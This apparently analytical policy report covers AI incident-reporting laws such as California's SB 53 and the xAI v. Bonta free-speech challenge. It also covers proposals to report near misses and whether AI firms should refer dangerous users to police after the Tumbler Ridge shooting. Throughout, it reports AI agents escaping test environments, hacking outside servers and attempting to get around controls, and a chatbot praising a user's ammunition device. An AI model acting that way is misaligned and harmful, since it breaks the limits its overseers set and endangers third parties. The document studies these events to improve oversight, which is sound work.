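The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and companies can invoke it. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests that a court may apply to a law that requires disclosure:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
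- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The main AI case concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech, was unconstitutionally vague and destroyed the value of its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to an extract from his opinion on The Volokh Conspiracy, he considered the disclosures commercial speech because they help people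 decide which AI model to use. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the most lenient test, and wrote that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A broad ruling in its favour could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for an advocacy group that supports AB 2013, told Transformer that he expected California to win. He also warned that repeated requests for injunctions could switch such laws on and off unpredictably. Some free speech advocates are on the state's side. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that transparency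 laws help users make informed decisions.

The Ninth Circuit has been stricter with laws that require companies to make judgements. In 2024 it blocked a Californian requirement for social media companies to report how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another for online services to assess the risks their products pose to children. It treated California's climate disclosure rules similarly on 9 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but the court held that the duties to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks probably violate the First Amendment.

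These rulings give some support to a harm threshold, because a developer who reports that a model injured someone on a particular date is stating a fact, while one who reports that its behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as SB 53 requires for deception, is closer to giving an opinion. But a theft of weights or an escape from a test is also a fact, so a legislature worried about the First Amendment could require developers to report these events without asking how dangerous they were.

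None of these cases concerned a report of a specific incident to a regulator. If such a report is confidential, it does not force a company to criticise its own product in public, and governments have long required private filings such as tax returns and notices of product defects. But a confidential report gives customers no information, so a state would find it harder to use Judge Bernal's reason for calling the disclosure commercial speech. In the 2024 case about children, California pointed out that the risk assessments would remain confidential, and the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment anyway.

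## The case for reporting dangers before harm happens

Supporters of a broader duty want developers to report some near misses and hazards as well as serious harm. A company would have to tell the regulator if someone stole a copy of its most capable model, or if an agent escaped its test environment, even if nobody was harmed. They argue that these reports arrive while people can still act on them, and that governments need them to decide which dangers warrant stricter rules.

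### Reporting first, answers later

Arnold and Llerena, writing shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, object to laws that make a company determine how serious an event was before it has to report it. SB 53's deception trigger, for example, requires the developer to judge the effect on catastrophic risk first. They argue that the report should come first because its purpose is to produce the information needed for such judgements.

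Outsiders who wanted answers from OpenAI did not know how hard the test environment had been to escape, whether the prompts had pushed the agents towards cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. If an agent escapes because the test environment was badly configured, the developer needs better engineers, but if it defeats strong controls without being prompted to, other developers may have the same problem with their next models. A regulator cannot tell these cases apart without the details, and a rule that requires reporting only once harm reaches a threshold lets the developer withhold them.

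Arnold and Llerena also argue that if a law covered only deaths and massive damage, developers would mostly report what the government already knew. A cyberattack that costs a billion dollars, for example, will usually be public well before a developer's 15 days to report it run out. Their claim is slightly too strong, though, because news of a disaster may not reveal that an AI model contributed to it.

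SB 53's reporting triggers are too narrow for its stated purpose. In the findings of *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), legislators called timely reports essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But three of the law's four triggers require harm, so they miss emerging risks that have not yet hurt anyone.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It also predicts that the reporting provisions will give lawmakers the information they need to refine the rules. These positions are consistent only if a risk can be demonstrated without an injury. For example, an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers has demonstrated a risk even if it does no lasting damage.

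An early report can also prompt other companies to check their own systems. Anthropic began searching its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

OpenAI made that disclosure without a clear legal duty under state law, so an opponent could reply that voluntary reporting works. Other cases weaken that argument. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test,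 and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Short reports about more events

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report in more situations but would keep most reports short. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm followed. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but not necessary, so a developer could no longer avoid reporting by arguing that neither had occurred.

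Their general test for what to report is how likely the information is to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. They think developers could report more kinds of event without much difficulty, because the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Legislators could keep today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

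Suppose an unreleased model finds an old password during a chemistry test and reads harmless files on a university's server. SB 53 would probably not require a report. Under Arnold and Llerena's approach, the developer would send a short notice because the behaviour was unexpected and a security control failed. The regulator could then ask for more information if the description was worrying or it had received similar notices from elsewhere.

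Supporters of early reporting are especially concerned about unreleased models. Developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own systems, and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. For the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. Customers and outside researchers cannot report problems with a model they have never used, so almost all such reports have to come from the developer.

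Arnold and Llerena also propose letting an agency write detailed rules. The agency could require reports on new kinds of events, stop requiring them for kinds of events once they are well understood, and specify what a report must contain. It would also need investigative powers, because officials often learn which details matter only after an event.

In exchange, most deadlines would be longer. Only a small group of the most severe incidents would need rapid reports, and developers could cover many others in periodic reports. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice and explain later. Arnold and Llerena say events like the Hugging Face attack might allow a slower timetable.

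A slow report may suit a regulator collecting lessons, but it does not help an organisation that has not yet discovered an intrusion. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, in its apology to Australia, admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A prompt notice followed by a later explanation would avoid this problem and still give engineers time to investigate.

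### When to escalate without waiting for harm

Gomez and colleagues ask which events are so dangerous that a company should escalate them at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. They give three conditions that together justify it:

- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts
- no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself

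The earlier comparison of benefits and drawbacks supports disclosing quickly, because a warning given only after the first injury may prevent almost no harm. The visibility condition covers cases in which a developer sees its model help someone with a weapon but does not see what the person does next. The police may find the person's laboratory without knowing about the conversations with the model.

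Developers would still struggle to apply these conditions to each event. Someone who steals a model's weights may be planning an attack or may only want to avoid paying for access, and the developer will rarely know which. The conditions are more useful to the people writing the rule, who can decide in advance which kinds of events are dangerous enough to report. The developer then only has to recognise such an event.

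Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It calls for immediate escalation if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other systems can instead lead to an alert, so that others can share information or offer support. An international response is a much bigger step than a short report to a state agency, so a duty to send brief reports could reasonably cover more than the framework's three automatic triggers.

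### How health, aviation and finance write their triggers

The International Health Regulations are the clearest precedent for automatic triggers. Countries must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza in people. Identifying the disease is enough to require notification, so a health ministry does not have to predict an epidemic. For other events, under the Regulations as adopted in 2005, countries must answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and notify if at least two answers are "yes". This gives some support to Arnold and Llerena's interest in unexpected events, although surprise alone does not require notification.

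The closest AI equivalents to a positive laboratory test for smallpox are the concrete events discussed in the previous section, such as a theft of weights or an intrusion into an outside server. Whether a developer "lost control" of an agent is easier to dispute, so loss of control is less suitable as an automatic trigger for reporting.

Aviation offers a precedent for learning from near misses. Gomez and colleagues cite Annex 13, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which requires no-blame investigations of near misses. If two airliners almost collide but land safely, investigators can still find out why the safeguards failed. Because the investigators don't assign blame, pilots and controllers have less reason to hide mistakes.

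GovAI proposes bringing part of this approach to AI by requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's reporting regime does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to count computer incidents together if they have the same root cause. Suppose a software fault locks clients out of a bank's payment service four times, affecting 30,000 different clients each time. No single failure exceeds the threshold of 100,000 clients, but the combined total of 120,000 does. SB 53 has no such rule, and its definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and damage from "a single incident".

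Gomez and colleagues propose grouping AI incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical flaw, a model capability or a context. If three developers each had an agent escape through the same fault in widely used testing software, each would see an isolated mishap. A regulator that received all three reports could see a fault that every user of the software needs to fix, but it would receive them only if developers had to report escapes that hurt nobody.

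### What the 2026 proposals would make reportable

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, which it had earlier opposed. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

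OpenAI defined those incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, so monitoring would not have to wait for damage. But the definition leaves out stolen weights and dangerous biological capabilities. It probably also wouldn't have covered the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed because, according to Hoefer, the State Department said the episode never compromised its systems. As Constantin describes it, the request also doesn't include a new duty to report what the monitoring finds.

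OpenAI may have had mixed motives for asking California for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports criticism that costly new rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may be less able to afford compliance. OpenAI says its own stronger safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed research. The concern about smaller competitors applies much more to continuous monitoring than to a one-page notice after an escape.

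GovAI's September proposals would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and colleagues, is more general. Its summary urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, but does not name a new trigger for reporting. It also treats the sorting of incoming reports as an early decision that will affect the law for years.

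On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told the Government Operations Agency to examine several changes to the state's AI laws. One was to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. According to the Governor of California's announcement, the agency's report of 18 November recommends expanding incident reporting and allowing the state to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

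The table compares how these proposals would probably treat three events in which nobody is hurt. Its entries for the Government Operations Agency's report are based on the order's wording and the governor's announcement.

| | A thief copies a frontier model's weights | An agent leaves a test and enters another company's server | A test finds that a model could help make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
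| SB 53 today | Not reportable | Reportable only if the deception trigger applies | Not reportable as an incident |
| Arnold and Llerena | Reportable | Reportable | Probably reportable |
| OpenAI's request | Outside its definition | Developer must monitor for it; no new reporting duty stated | Outside its definition |
| GovAI | Probably reportable as a near miss | Reportable | Unclear, because it is a hazard and not an event |
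| Government Operations Agency | Unclear | Probably reportable | Unclear |

Most of these proposals would therefore require reports of an agent's escape, but there is less agreement about whether to require reports of a dangerous capability that has not yet caused an event. California Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in AI regulation.

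Duties on frontier developers would still leave some dangers unreported. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model may never learn that somebody has used it this way. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

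### Can a broad trigger be clear?

Arnold and Llerena's general test is, if anything, vaguer than the law they criticise. A company cannot easily know which facts would change the government's understanding of AI risk, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether a result was unexpected. A prosecutor looking back after a disaster might find almost any odd test result significant.

Their test would work better as guidance for the agency that writes the rules. The agency could turn it into a published list of events, and a company would face penalties only for failing to report something on the list. One entry might be a model entering a computer system without the system owner's permission. A developer can check that against its records without deciding what the model was trying to do. Companies could report other surprises voluntarily.

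A drawback of this solution is that it moves a political decision from the legislature to an agency, where companies will also lobby for narrow definitions. A list will also always lag behind new kinds of incident, although an agency can usually amend it faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

California's order could run into the same difficulty because it would expand the law around "loss of control", which Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define and prove. If the new law removed the requirement for death or injury but kept that phrase, developers could still argue that an agent that hacked another company had remained under control because an engineer was able to shut it down.

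### Can a regulator handle the extra reports?

A broad duty will produce many reports of little interest, but most need no individual review. In the previous section's illustration, ten developers sent 3,000 reports a month. Suppose they instead send individual notices only for the 1% of events in which a model reached an outside system, and monthly totals for the rest. The regulator then has 30 notices to review, which takes 60 hours instead of 6,000. Even if it also spends eight hours on each developer's monthly summary, the total is 140 hours a month, or roughly one full-time employee.

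Reporting routine events as monthly totals saves work only if developers sort events honestly and competently. A company could hide an alarming case in its monthly total, so the regulator would need the power to inspect a sample of the underlying records.

Monthly totals can also reveal a problem that no single report would show. Financial firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose applying the same principle to continuing harms from AI when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. If one developer's count of attempts to get around controls rose from 300 to 900 in a month, the regulator could ask why. The cause might be a more dangerous model or better monitoring.

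### The incentive not to look

The most difficult objection is that a duty to report gives developers an incentive, raised in the previous section, not to look for problems. This incentive is stronger for near misses than for serious injuries, which tend to come to light eventually. An escape that damages nothing may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs. Victims will not reliably report such incidents either, because they may not notice them, as happened with the intrusions by Anthropic's models.

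Arnold and Llerena's answer is to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, similar to the minimum testing rule mentioned earlier. The compulsory monitoring OpenAI requested would make it harder for developers to remain ignorant, and a separate rule could require them to report what they found. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. An investigator could then check whether a company had missed an incident or ignored it.

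The other approach is to reduce the downsides for companies that find problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also favour periodic reports, citing the evaluation organisation METR, which argues that a regular schedule removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a model's release. GovAI recommends trialling "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports.

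A safe harbour that is too generous would let a careless company escape the consequences of an accident by reporting it. A narrower one could stop the regulator from using the report as grounds for a fine but leave the company liable for harm to others and for breaking other safety rules. That would remove only part of the incentive to keep quiet, since a company might still fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Minimum rules on monitoring and record-keeping would still be necessary, and complying with them would cost developers considerably more than reporting.

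## Whether AI companies should report dangerous users to the police

Canadian and American law allow an AI company to tell the police about a user who seems dangerous, but generally do not require it. Under Canada's privacy statute, a company "may" disclose personal information in such cases, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, and Van Dort found no American law that requires providers to report credible threats of violence. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for reporting. The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, made this controversial because OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

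### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees knew about the account and some wanted to call the police. OpenAI's rule, quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, was to report a user if reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company closed the account but did not report it to the police, because it decided the account did not meet this standard.

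On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The next day, at a meeting arranged weeks before, OpenAI staff and a representative of the provincial government discussed opening an office in Canada. According to the province, the OpenAI staff did not mention that they might have evidence. On 12 February the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

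After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. Closing the first account had not kept her off ChatGPT or put her in touch with anyone who could help.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The government of British Columbia believes that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Robert Diab, a law professor, is more doubtful. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, he writes that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had answered several mental-health calls at her home, and she had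 been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized firearms from the household, but the lawful owner petitioned for their return.

Diab takes this to mean that the professionals closest to her already understood much of the risk. But they apparently did not know what she had been typing into ChatGPT, and new evidence of an interest in shootings could affect how the police treat a household with guns. The history is therefore also a reason to combine the company's information with the police's.

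### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months earlier, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers no longer expect a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack before treating the danger as imminent. Under the revised criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its software should be.

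OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the process in four stages:

1. Automated systems scan content and behaviour for signs of a violation.
2. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, including earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts assisting on difficult ones.
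4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The last stage is worded almost the same as the rule under which OpenAI did not report to the police in 2025, yet the company says it would now decide differently. How reviewers interpret a threshold can evidently matter more than its wording, so it is hard for outsiders to judge a company by its published policy.

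Figures on referrals would help, but OpenAI publishes few. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 766 ordinary government requests for user data, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation (about 700 a day), which American law requires. It doesn't list how many threats of violence OpenAI referred to the police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year. Diab writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to review past cases again.

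Less is public about other developers' referrals to the police. Anthropic publishes a periodic report on government requests for its users' data, but those requests are different from a company's own decision to call the police. A user banned by one company can open an account with another, which may have a different threshold and no record of the ban.

### The response in court and in Parliament

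British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, after families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims had already sued the company. When the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the case, she said OpenAI had refused to give the province the killer's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). On 3 December, U.S. federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the logs be released on 8 December. The main exception is conversations about weapons and explosives, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

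Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Whether a company may volunteer the contents of messages to American authorities usually depends on that Act's emergency exception. If other courts agree with Corley, the Act may restrict chatbot companies less than they have assumed. However, the ruling was about whether to seal court documents, so it does not settle whether the Act applies.

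The suits may do little to clarify whether AI companies have a duty to call the police. A central issue, according to Corley, is how ChatGPT responded to a troubled user who identified herself as a minor. *Mother Jones* magazine reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she made and suggested ways to improve it. If that is right, a court could find OpenAI negligent for what its product did without deciding whether the company should have reported her.

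Within weeks of the shooting, ministers in Ottawa threatened to legislate. On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots through a new Digital Safety Commission, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under section 51 of the Parliament of Canada's text, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious bodily harm, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person.

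The chatbot provisions do not require companies to notify the police. Section 58 would require companies to tell the Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications they made, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The published version of this information would omit the circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Section 52 would let the government add, by regulation, measures for users who express violent intentions, and these might one day include referrals to the police.

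The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that the online safety bill gave British Columbia less than it wanted. In September, Attorney General Niki Sharma asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reported that the government was willing to change it.

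### The case for a legal duty

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must contact the police. He called OpenAI's February promises "cold comfort" to the people affected. He said the company's mistake shows that "these companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). Unlike OpenAI's voluntary promises, a national rule would also cover the company's competitors.

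Bélisle-Pipon, a researcher in health ethics, adds that OpenAI made something like a clinical judgement without clinical staff. Content moderators are trained to apply a usage policy, not to distinguish a violent fantasy from an intention to act, as forensic psychologists are. Banning the account may have solved the company's problem, but it didn't help a person with violent thoughts get treatment. Canadian privacy law permits disclosure in an emergency, but Bélisle-Pipon argues that its drafters had clear-cut crises in mind, and that a foreign company unsure of its legal position will tend to do nothing.

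Bélisle-Pipon therefore proposes binding thresholds, clearer legal permission to disclose, and an independent commission where trained threat assessors would examine serious cases. A referral to the commission would not automatically send armed officers to someone's home.

Van Dort, writing for a Minnesota law journal, proposes a reporting rule modeled on American child-protection law. That law requires providers that learn of child exploitation material to report it to a national tipline, which passes reports to the police, but it does not require them to search for the material. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeated violations. Under Van Dort's proposal, AI companies would report serious threats to a similar tipline, and a body of experts would decide which ones the police should see. She accepts that this might not resolve a hard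 case like Tumbler Ridge, but it would at least make companies report clear threats.

Van Dort also cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to promptly inform the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty applies to private chatbot conversations, because the duty covers services that store information for their users.

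The rules for reporting child exploitation are an imperfect model for reporting threats of violence. Possessing an abusive image is usually a crime in itself, and software can often recognise a known image by matching its digital fingerprint. A conversation about a shooting may be evidence of a plan, a draft of a crime novel or an angry person venting, so someone has to predict what the user will do next.

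### Why most automated flags would be wrong

Rare events are hard to predict, even with accurate software. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 million people use a chatbot over a year and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The company's software flags 90% of those 100 people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

The software correctly flags 90 people. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900, or about 100,000 people who are planning nothing. Only one flag in about 1,100 is correct. In general, if *b* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous users the software catches, and *f* is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, then

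> share of flags that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is one in a million, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so 0.09% of flags are correct. If engineers made false flags ten times rarer, there would still be about 10,000 false flags for every 90 correct ones.

Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a first reviewer forwards 80% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones, and that a panel of experts then forwards 90% of the dangerous cases it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

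| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by first reviewer | 72 | About 1,000 | 7% |
| Referred to the police after expert review | 65 | About 50 | 56% |

The police would receive about 115 referrals, and more than half would concern a real plan. But the process would miss 35 of the 100 dangerous users, up from 10 with the software alone.

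Lowering the last threshold would catch some of them. If the company skipped the expert panel and referred everyone the first reviewer passed on, the police would hear about seven more real plans and about 950 more people who were planning nothing. If each plan would kill two people and referrals stopped half the plans, the change would save about seven lives a year. Many people would think that worth 950 phone calls from a trained counsellor, but fewer would accept 950 visits from armed police, particularly since Van Dort warns that a visit can startle someone and escalate. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a referral.

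The table makes human review look better than it is, because it is based on the assumption that reviewers make different mistakes from the software. Both read the same conversation. A reviewer who sees the whole exchange can often tell that someone is writing a novel, which removes many false flags, but usually can't tell whether a person who sounds serious owns a gun or has been violent before. Diab points out that professional threat assessments depend on this kind of information, and that health-care workers struggle with these assessments even when they have the information.

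These odds are a strong argument against sending automated flags straight to the police. They are also a problem for Van Dort's tipline, because she suggests that companies report content their algorithms flag as a serious threat. In the example, the expert body would receive about 100,000 reports a year from one company. If each report took half an hour to assess, the body would need nearly 30 full-time assessors.

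But the odds do not explain what happened in June 2025, because the software had already passed Van Rootselaar's account to human reviewers, and some of them wanted to call the police. A duty to report only users whom trained reviewers had judged dangerous would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every flag. Whether the narrower duty would have covered her depends on how the law defined "dangerous", since OpenAI's reviewers found no imminent threat under the criteria at the time.

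Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer whom Q107 interviewed, considers "imminent" the key word. She thinks a lower threshold would stigmatise harmless people, while one too high would miss genuine threats, as may have happened in this case. Researchers could better weigh these two risks if companies published how many users they had banned for threats and what happened to those users afterwards. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina has called for such data.

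### Privacy and the incentive to over-report

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower reporting thresholds, even though he thinks in hindsight that a report would have been better. People now write almost everything through a technology company, so he sees no clear reason why a reporting rule would stay limited to chatbots. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw little difference between an email and a chat.

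OpenAI already scans conversations, so requiring it to report what it finds would not create the surveillance. But a requirement could change how companies decide whom to report. A company that can be fined for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless person has a reason to report whenever it is in doubt. Diab expects such a duty to flood the police with ambiguous cases, each of which officers would have to investigate before dismissing it.

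A duty to report that begins only when an employee reads a flagged conversation could reduce reporting, because companies would have an incentive not to look, as with incident reports. McQuinn described this attitude among social media firms that had cut their safety teams: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible." Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to look for threats, but that would make voluntary monitoring compulsory.

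Compulsory monitoring raises a constitutional problem as well. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked to what extent private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". If the government orders a company to search private conversations for evidence, a court may apply the same limits as it would to a police search. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's compatibility with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, even though the bill's chatbot provisions do not require companies to report users to the police.

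Some critics think the bill will lead to over-reporting anyway. An Epoch Times article on its AI provisions argues that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that nothing in the Act would require operators to search proactively for harmful content. But section 51 does require a form of monitoring, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses a violent intention unless something detects that intention. The detection could happen within the conversation, without an employee or the police seeing it.

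An expert commission would reduce over-reporting but would still, in Diab's view, lack context, because it would assess fragments of conversation without knowing about the rest of the user's life. The commission could overcome this if the law let it consult police and medical records. But it would then examine the records of many people who had done nothing more than write something that software had flagged, which is a much greater intrusion than reading a chat.

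In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating cases and report each year how many disclosures they made to the police. If the standards prove inadequate, the government could develop uniform ones. Section 58 of Bill C-34 largely follows this approach. Diab prefers better mental-health care and voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies, developed with the police and health professionals.

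Publishing the rules would address part of Eby's complaint, because the public could see that a company's threshold was too high before a tragedy occurred. But a company that ignored its published threshold might still face no penalty. Parliament could require companies to follow the criteria they publish, much as California requires large frontier developers to follow their safety frameworks. Companies could still choose a high threshold, but they would face consequences for not following it.

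### What happened when therapists had to warn

Diab also fears that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think a conversation could bring the police to their door. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that users were angry when OpenAI revealed it might refer threats to the police. Their anger online does not show that people changed what they typed. Better evidence comes from therapists, who have faced duties to warn since the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling.

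The economist Griffin Edwards examined the effect of those duties on homicides in *Doing Their Duty*, published in *The Journal of Law and Economics* in 2014. American states adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and some required therapists to act while others only permitted it. Edwards used these differences to compare homicide rates with and without the laws, controlling for lasting differences between states. He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%.

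The proposed explanation is that mandatory warnings discourage treatment. A patient who expects the therapist to call the police may hide violent thoughts or stay away, and a therapist who fears being sued may avoid patients who seem dangerous. If so, the law protects some people through warnings but exposes others to violence that treatment would have prevented.

The 5% figure warrants caution. Edwards had data on states, not patients, so the study cannot show that the additional killers had avoided therapy. States also did not adopt these laws at random. If a state passed one while violence was rising for some other reason, the estimated effect of the law could include that rise.

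The estimate is also large for the proposed mechanism. If people who would otherwise have been in therapy commit 10% of a state's homicides, the law would have to increase their killings by half to raise the state's total by 5%. If they commit only 5% of homicides, the law would have to double their killings.

Later statistical work gives another reason to doubt Edwards's figure. In *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021), the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that comparisons of this general type can mislead when places adopt a policy at different times and its effect changes over the years. This happens because places that already have the policy are partly used as a benchmark for those that adopt it later. This does not show that Edwards was wrong, but a reanalysis with newer methods would be more useful than the original figure.

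The finding may also apply poorly to AI. Because a chatbot is not a therapist, someone who stops confiding in one may lose little, or may even turn to a person who can help. But users can change chatbots far more easily than therapists. A user who worries about the police can download an open model and run it on a home computer, where no company would see the conversation.

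## Whether the current thresholds catch the incidents that matter

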